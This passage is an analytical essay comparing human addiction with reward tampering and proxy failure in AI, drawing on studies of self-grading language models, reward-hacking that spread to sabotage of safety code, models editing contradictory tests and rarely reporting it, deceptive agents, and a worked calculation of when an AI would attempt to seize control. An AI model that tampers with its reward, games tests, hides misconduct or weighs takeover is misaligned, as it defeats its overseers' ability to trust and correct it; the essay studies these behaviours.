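Some researchers expect capable agents to interfere with their own reward even without a drug. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as an agent interfering with the process that produces its reward, and counts Olds and Milner's rats and pleasure-giving drugs as examples. The paper also mentions a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run any code by making certain moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. An agent that maximises reward has a reason to do this whenever it can. But the paper defines a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimises reward, so its analysis leaves open whether training produces such agents.

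Some alignment researchers argue that AI systems trained by reward usually do not become addicted to it. In common training methods, reward strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded act. A robot that earns reward for binning rubbish will mostly have been processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens that processing. Suppose the robot later discovers a button that delivers reward directly. It has never earned reward by thinking about reward, so it may have no motive to press the button. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would gradually replace its interest in rubbish with an interest in buttons. Similarly, many people avoid cocaine, even though they know it would be very rewarding, because they do not want to stop caring about other things.

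Some mathematical theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion, since they guarantee that certain learning algorithms will eventually find whatever behaviour earns the most reward, but they typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A person who learned this way would be bound to try cocaine and, if nothing else were as rewarding, would end up crossing the world to get it. Real people do not explore like that, and an AI system that did so in the real world would probably destroy itself first. The remaining danger is that an agent might press the button by accident before it has learned to care about anything else. Designers would need to guard against this, much as parents keep cocaine away from infants.

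This argument is weaker for language models than for agents that start training with no knowledge. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has learned from a great deal of text about reward, tests and cheating. It may therefore start reasoning about how to earn reward early in reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen that reasoning when it succeeds.

The type of network matters too. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network with no memory learns to choose left, and it keeps choosing left if the levers are swapped after training ends. A network that receives its recent rewards as input, and has trained through many such swaps, will change levers after a few failures even though its weights are now fixed. It has learned a general strategy for finding reward. Psychologists draw a similar distinction in rats by making a food nauseating after the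 rats have learned to press a lever for it. Rats with limited training stop pressing, because they are acting on the expected outcome, but after long training they keep pressing out of habit. So reward can become a trained system's goal, but training by reward is not enough to show that it has.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes distinguishes a weak and a strong wireheading drive in agents that plan ahead. An agent with the weak drive wants more reward if other things are equal, while an agent with the strong drive cares only about reward. He thinks nearly all people have at most the weak drive and expects the same of AI systems that learn in a similar way. When an unexpected reward arrives, the learning process gives credit to whatever the agent is thinking about at the time, which is sometimes reward itself but more often food, a friend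 or the task.

Byrnes calls one of his reasons "finders keepers" and relates it to blocking. A child learns that sweets predict a pleasant reward. Years later, the same person learns that certain brain signals predict it too, but the reward is no longer a surprise, so there is no prediction error to make the signals desirable in themselves. This protection would fail if Redish's original model were right about drugs, because a constant surge would keep attaching value to anything present when the reward arrived. An AI system with an ordinary learning rule has no such surge, but it could still come to desire reward if it learned to predict success from reward before anything else. That is more plausible for a language model that already has the concept of reward.

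### Evidence from language models

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave language models direct control of their reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In the control condition, the reward was an outside score of the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

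Under self-grading, Llama's reward on the summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92, compared with about 0.55 in the honest condition, so controlling the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. Part of the remaining gap may come from the scoring method, which measures overlap with a reference summary and rarely gives even a good summary a score close to 1. The inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75 percent of the answers right, so a model can take easy reward and still do the task.

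Africa and Ting also prove that, if an action always yields the maximum reward and honest work always yields less, the best policy for earning reward is to take that action every time. This explains why training favours high grades, but it does not show that the models want reward. Each high grade earned a high reward, so training made high grades more likely, and a model could learn this without knowing what the grade was for. One test would be to reward low grades instead, explain the change to the trained model and see whether it switched without further training. The experiment did not include such a test, and Africa and Ting caution that larger models might behave differently.

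Researchers at Anthropic reported a more worrying result in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tasks, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that what the model learned depended on what cheating meant in context as well as on the reward. The spread from cheating to other misbehaviour also differs from the usual course of addiction, in which a person's interests narrow towards one goal.

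### How far Lewis's account applies

The AI research draws on dopamine models rather than on Lewis, but his learning model fits these results better in some ways. Self-grading produced something like the deep habits he describes. Repetition strengthened an easy act, and in Llama's case the harder and more useful one almost disappeared. The Snake agents that settled into poor play also resemble the people Lewis describes whose options have narrowed, although the agents may have settled there because they explored too little.

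The comparison with drugs is weaker, because nothing in these systems bypasses the learning rule. In the self-grading experiment, the training algorithm compared each reward with a running average of recent rewards. Once the model was giving itself nearly full marks every time, the average rose to almost the same level, leaving little error to learn from. In Redish's account, a drug produces a new error with every dose. This difference matters less for Lewis, who thinks gambling can become an addiction without a drug. But he also relies on a desire that returns after each reward, and the reward in these experiments has no comparable after-effect that would make a model seek it again.

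Most deployed AI models also do not update their weights as people use them, so giving a flattering answer repeatedly does not make a model more disposed to give it in future conversations. A person's drug habit, by contrast, can deepen with each use. A model can adapt to what appears in a conversation, but this normally leaves its weights unchanged. Systems that keep learning after release are a closer match to addiction. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes", and an algorithm that kept learning from those responses could become steadily better at doing so.

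In temporal-difference learning, the value of an act falls when the reward stops coming. A finished model's weights are fixed, so it no longer learns from the absence of reward, and a bad habit from training can persist indefinitely. Lewis describes recovering addicts as forming new goals of their own, but a model's developers would have to retrain it to remove the habit.

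## Do AI systems choose a proxy as a person chooses a drug?

Under the choice model, addiction is a series of choices that seem good at the time and work out badly. An AI system that exploits its score also takes an option that does well by one measure and badly by another. In both cases, a measurable signal no longer tracks the goal it was supposed to serve. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) calls this proxy failure.

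### Addiction as proxy failure

Their opening example is a campaign against rats in Hanoi in 1902. French colonial officials paid residents for rat corpses and later for tails alone. Residents turned in thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear around the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty.

John and colleagues describe such cases with four terms. A *regulator* (the colonial government) has a *goal* (fewer rats) and rewards or selects *agents* (the residents) according to a *proxy* (tails). In addiction, the regulator is the brain system that sets priorities among actions, the goal is the person's wellbeing and the proxy is the dopamine signal. The agents are the brain's representations of possible actions, which compete for attention and time. A drug raises the proxy directly, so the representations of drug use get stronger without anyone trying to cheat. They treat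 AI in the same way, with possible strategies as the agents. This account describes training more accurately than the image of a machine that craves its score.

Pressure towards failure arises when feedback based on the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well. Drug use and reinforcement learning both meet these conditions. The pressure does not always lead to failure, since self-control, laws and other people keep most drug use in check.

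The framework also covers school tests and peacocks' tails, so it cannot explain what is distinctive about addiction. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, a commentary on the paper, Ainslie (2024) argues that the brain rewards addictive and adaptive choices in the same way and that they differ only in the time course of their rewards. He would say that a drug has hijacked a person only if the preference for it is temporary. The preference might be temporary because of hyperbolic discounting or a burst of appetite that the person failed to anticipate. Someone who preferred the drug however far in the future it was would simply have it as a goal.

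By Ainslie's standard, an AI system that always prefers a high score to useful work has a goal its designers dislike, not an addiction. To resemble an addicted person, it would have to prefer the useful work in advance and switch when the easy score came within reach.

### Addicted people and deceptive agents

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare people with addictions to misaligned AI agents, whose goals conflict with what their designers intended. They start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. He listed five: acquiring resources, improving technology, protecting one's goals from change, staying alive and becoming more intelligent. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find the first three in addicted people. They think drug culture protects the goal of using drugs, usually without the person intending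 it, by separating users from people who might help them stop.

Their main example of deception is a young heroin user, a composite of several patients whom Mir-Montazeri met as a doctor on a psychiatric ward. He repeatedly comes home in tears, asks to sleep on the couch and disappears days later with the family's money. He needs his family's help, which they will give only if they believe he wants to stop, so he has an incentive to seem to share their goal. An AI agent that depended on its developers for resources could have the same incentive. The comparison fits less well for an agent that deceives its developers to avoid retraining, because addicted people rarely face an immediate threat of having their goals changed.

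Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner define addiction as a chronically relapsing disorder and rely on clinic patients, the sample that Heyman considers unrepresentative. Patients on a ward may also be able to get a prescription or a bed by misleading a doctor. In a footnote, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner add that addicted people seem to lie only when they can gain something by it, which is close to Heyman's definition of voluntary behaviour. It also means that a conflict of goals and a need for cooperation are enough to explain the deception without a diseased brain, and they acknowledge that people and animals without addictions deceive in the same way.

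The essay also matches treatments for addiction to AI safety measures:

| Treatment | Proposed counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Medication that reduces craving | Editing the model's internal representation of reward |
| Substitutes such as methadone | Offering a less harmful version of what the AI wants |
| Motivational interviewing, in which patients discuss what they value | Giving the AI other values that compete with the harmful goal |
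| Group therapy | Several AI systems monitoring each other |
| Prevention | Building systems with mathematical guarantees of safety |

Some of these pairings are of little use to developers. Motivational interviewing helps because a patient who values honesty or success can see that drug use conflicts with it. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner admit that putting such values into an AI is essentially the alignment problem itself. They also say that patients must want to recover, and that an AI with a single goal would have no reason to.

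### Language models at slot machines

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave four language models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30 percent chance of paying three times the stake, so the average loss was 10 percent of the money bet. After each round the model could bet again or quit. In one condition every bet was $10, and in the other the model chose an amount from $5 to $100. The researchers added up to five statements to the prompt, such as an instruction to double the money or a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern. Each model played 3,200 games.

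| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Average loss, variable bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | $11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | $7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3% | 48% | $27 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 21% | $52 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that more freedom makes the models gamble more recklessly, but some of the difference in bankruptcies follows from the bet sizes allowed. A player who starts with $100 and bets $10 at a time must lose at least ten bets to go bankrupt, and the models quit after two to six rounds on average. With variable bets, a player can bet all $100 at once, which has a 70 percent chance of bankrupting them.

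The instruction to double the money also makes large bets sensible. A player who keeps making $10 bets until reaching $200 or running out of money succeeds only about 25 percent of the time. Betting $50 first gives a 30 percent chance of reaching $200 on that bet, because a win returns $150 to the $50 left over. If the player always bets just enough to reach $200 with a win, or everything when there is too little left for that, the chance of success is about 45 percent. Quitting at once would best protect the money, but it could not achieve the prompt's goal of doubling it.

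The study's "irrationality index" is also weaker evidence than it seems. It combines the average share of the balance that the model bets (weighted 0.4), how often the model raises its bet after a loss (0.3), and how often it bets at least half its balance (0.3). The index correlates strongly with bankruptcy (0.77 to 0.93), but large bets both raise the index and cause bankruptcy, so a strong correlation was likely.

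Other results look more like human gambling. Reminding the models of the threefold payout, which the basic prompt had already given, raised bankruptcy by 8.7 percentage points. The models raised their bets 14.5 percent of the time after one win and 22 percent after five wins in a row, although previous wins had no effect on the odds. After losses, they raised their bets only 7 to 10 percent of the time. In one transcript, a model with $260 set itself a target of $400, bet everything and won $780. It then bet all $780 and lost. This resembles the broken resolutions that Ainslie describes, but it is a single case the researchers picked out, and both bets exceed the $100 limit in the study's design.

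Imitation could explain much of this behaviour, since the models have learned from text by and about gamblers. Lee and colleagues argue against this explanation using another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. They identified patterns of internal activity that differed between games that ended in bankruptcy and games in which the model quit. Inserting the patterns associated with quitting into risky situations reduced the bankruptcy rate by 14 percentage points, and inserting those associated with bankruptcy raised it by about 12. This is good evidence that the patterns affect betting, but a model that only imitated gamblers would also rely on internal activity, so the result cannot distinguish imitation from addiction. Each game also started afresh with the same weights, whereas a gambling addiction develops over months or years.

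### Digital "drugs"

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues searched for the inputs that AI models like most, which they call euphorics or "AI drugs". They had models choose between two experiences at a time, used the choices to score each experience, and then altered text or images to raise that score. The images began as random noise, and an algorithm adjusted the pixels over 500 steps. The results still look like noise to people, but the models described kittens, baby pandas and a smiling woman holding a baby. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, the images ranked above at least 97 percent of 644 written descriptions, including one of a cure for cancer.

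The researchers then tested whether models would keep returning to these images. A model faced four options that looked the same. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant natural images, one to unpleasant natural images, and one to "dysphoric" images that the researchers had optimised to score badly. The model had to try each option once in the first four rounds, then chose freely in the remaining 96. Random choice would pick the euphoric option 25 percent of the time. Qwen 2.5 VL 32B picked it 61 percent of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78 percent and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82 percent.

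The Center for AI Safety calls this "addiction-like behavior", but a stable preference explains it equally well. The euphoric option carried no penalty, and choosing it did not make any later option worse. A person offered a choice of four free snacks 100 times might choose chocolate 82 times without being addicted to it. The researchers had also designed the images to be preferred in this kind of choice.

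Heyman's model suggests a better test, though the study does not use his work. Each euphoric choice could reduce the value of all four options in later rounds, as drug use does in his account of melioration. An AI model that kept choosing the images after seeing these values fall would behave more like an addicted person. To apply Ainslie's standard, researchers could ask the model to plan its choices and then check whether it kept to the plan.

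The images also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and made their writing more cheerful, while barely changing their scores on standard ability tests. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that such evidence does not distinguish pleasant states from preferences, judgements or role-play. Asking a model which experience made it happier assumes that it can be happy, which may prompt it to play a character who can. Williams also notes that the study did not test whether models act to change their own internal state, as a person does by taking a painkiller. Drug users often want the state that the drug produces, but a model might choose a euphoric image because it prefers what the image shows.

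Imitation of human text explains less here than it does for gambling. It may account for the kittens and babies, but the models did not learn to like coloured noise from human writing. The images also have little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for. Most likely, the researchers found unusual inputs that score very highly on one model's preferences.

If euphorics worked like drugs, models should also give up a lot to get them. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that models became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse when researchers promised further exposure. The effect was small, at no more than 10 percentage points in most cases and usually below 5, according to *AI "Euphorics" Experiments*. Safety training may outweigh the preference, or the preference may be a weak incentive.

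*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a similar gap between what models prefer and how they behave, though some outcomes did affect their work. When a writing or translation task would benefit a harmful cause, judges preferred the model's work to work done for an ordinary competition only 40.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The models had probably learned to oppose these causes in safety training, so the result shows that consequences can affect a model's effort, but not that a favourite input would.

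### Patience, rival goals and growing ability

Heyman and Ainslie both explain addiction partly by steep discounting of delayed rewards. Ren told Gioino that AI models also discount future money, although he knew of no laboratory that trains them to. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models a questionnaire of 27 choices, such as $11 today or $30 in a week. Heroin users show steeper discounting on this questionnaire than other people. In the hyperbolic formula, a person who takes the $11 has a discount rate, *k*, of at least 0.25 per day.

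Telling models that they were under pressure raised their discount rate, *k*, 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold when they had already answered the questions once in the same conversation. A person's discount rate is fairly stable over a year, so these models were probably responding to what the conversation seemed to call for. An AI system also doesn't need to be impatient to pursue a proxy. A patient agent could behave well for a long time before taking control of its reward, which would make it harder to catch than an impatient one.

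Ozer and Nti's second experiment bears on whether models respond to consequences, which is Heyman's test of voluntary behaviour. They gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The models had to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but the instructions also said that a solution had to pass every test. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of attempts, Qwen in 69 percent and DeepSeek in 65 percent, while two Claude models never cheated. A threat of shutdown had no reliable effect, and neither did a notice that a human auditor would review every change. But when the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, there was no cheating in any of the 280 attempts, including those by models that had cheated before.

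Clearer instructions would be enough to stop few people with an addiction. The models seem to have treated passing the tests as part of the job, and had no strong attachment to it once the instructions made clear that it wasn't. But confusion alone doesn't explain their behaviour, because the three that cheated recognised the contradiction in their reasoning 95 percent of the time and clearly reported it only 27 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 had also never endorsed a shortcut when asked about hypothetical dilemmas, which supports Mir-Montazeri's practice of giving more weight to patients' actions than to their words.

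People who quit drugs usually have something else they want. Byrnes has discussed a hypothetical AI that wants only for a person to press its reward button. One critic objected that people with addictions often wish they did not want the drug, or look for a better one. Byrnes replied that the wish to stop comes from a person's many other drives, which the designers of this AI would have removed. He compared the result to depression, in which everything a person used to enjoy loses its appeal, except that the AI would still want the button pressed. If the AI tried other buttons, it would get no reward and soon learn that only the real one worked.

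Byrnes's first reply is convincing for an AI with no other goals, and it implies that such an AI would lack the usual route to recovery that Heyman describes. His second reply depends on the AI continuing to learn while people use it, which most current models do not do. He calls the design a terrible plan and expects its security measures to fail against a superintelligent system.

Addiction also tends to weaken the addicted person. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner think declining mental ability limits the harm that person can do, and see no such limit for AI by default. Another participant in the discussion with Byrnes argued that, under a well-designed reward function, earning reward could make an AI steadily more capable. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner mention giving an AI less computing power as it accumulates reward. This would create a similar limit but also penalise a system that earned its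 reward by doing its task as intended.

This difference removes most of what the choice model is meant to explain. Heyman uses melioration to explain why addicted people harm themselves by their own standards. If exploiting a proxy makes an AI more capable and doesn't damage anything it values, the AI can choose the proxy while foreseeing all the consequences, and the harm falls on other people.

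### Satisfying cheap preferences

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that developers satisfy an AI system's unintended preferences when this is easy to do. A system that gets what it wants by cooperating has less reason to work against its developers. For example, if it wants a high score, developers could promise it one as long as they don't catch it misbehaving.

The proposal resembles substitution treatment, which makes a drug habit safer without requiring abstinence. Methadone is an opioid like heroin, but it produces less euphoria and binds tightly to the same receptors, so heroin taken afterwards has less effect. A promised score has no such blocking effect and works only if the AI's desire for reward can be nearly satisfied.

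Suppose an AI is promised a reward worth 0.95 for cooperating, while an attempt to seize control has a 50 percent chance of success and brings nothing if it fails. If no amount of reward is worth more than 1 to the AI, the attempt is worth at most 0.5, so cooperating is better. If success could bring a reward worth 1,000, the attempt is worth 500, and the promised reward is too small to change the AI's choice.

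The proposal also resembles contingency management because the system gets the promised score only if it behaves well. Developers would need a test for misconduct as reliable as the clinics' urine tests, or they would reward systems that had learned to hide their misconduct. They would also have to keep the promised score separate from the reward used in training, since training on a high score for poor work would teach the system to do poor work.
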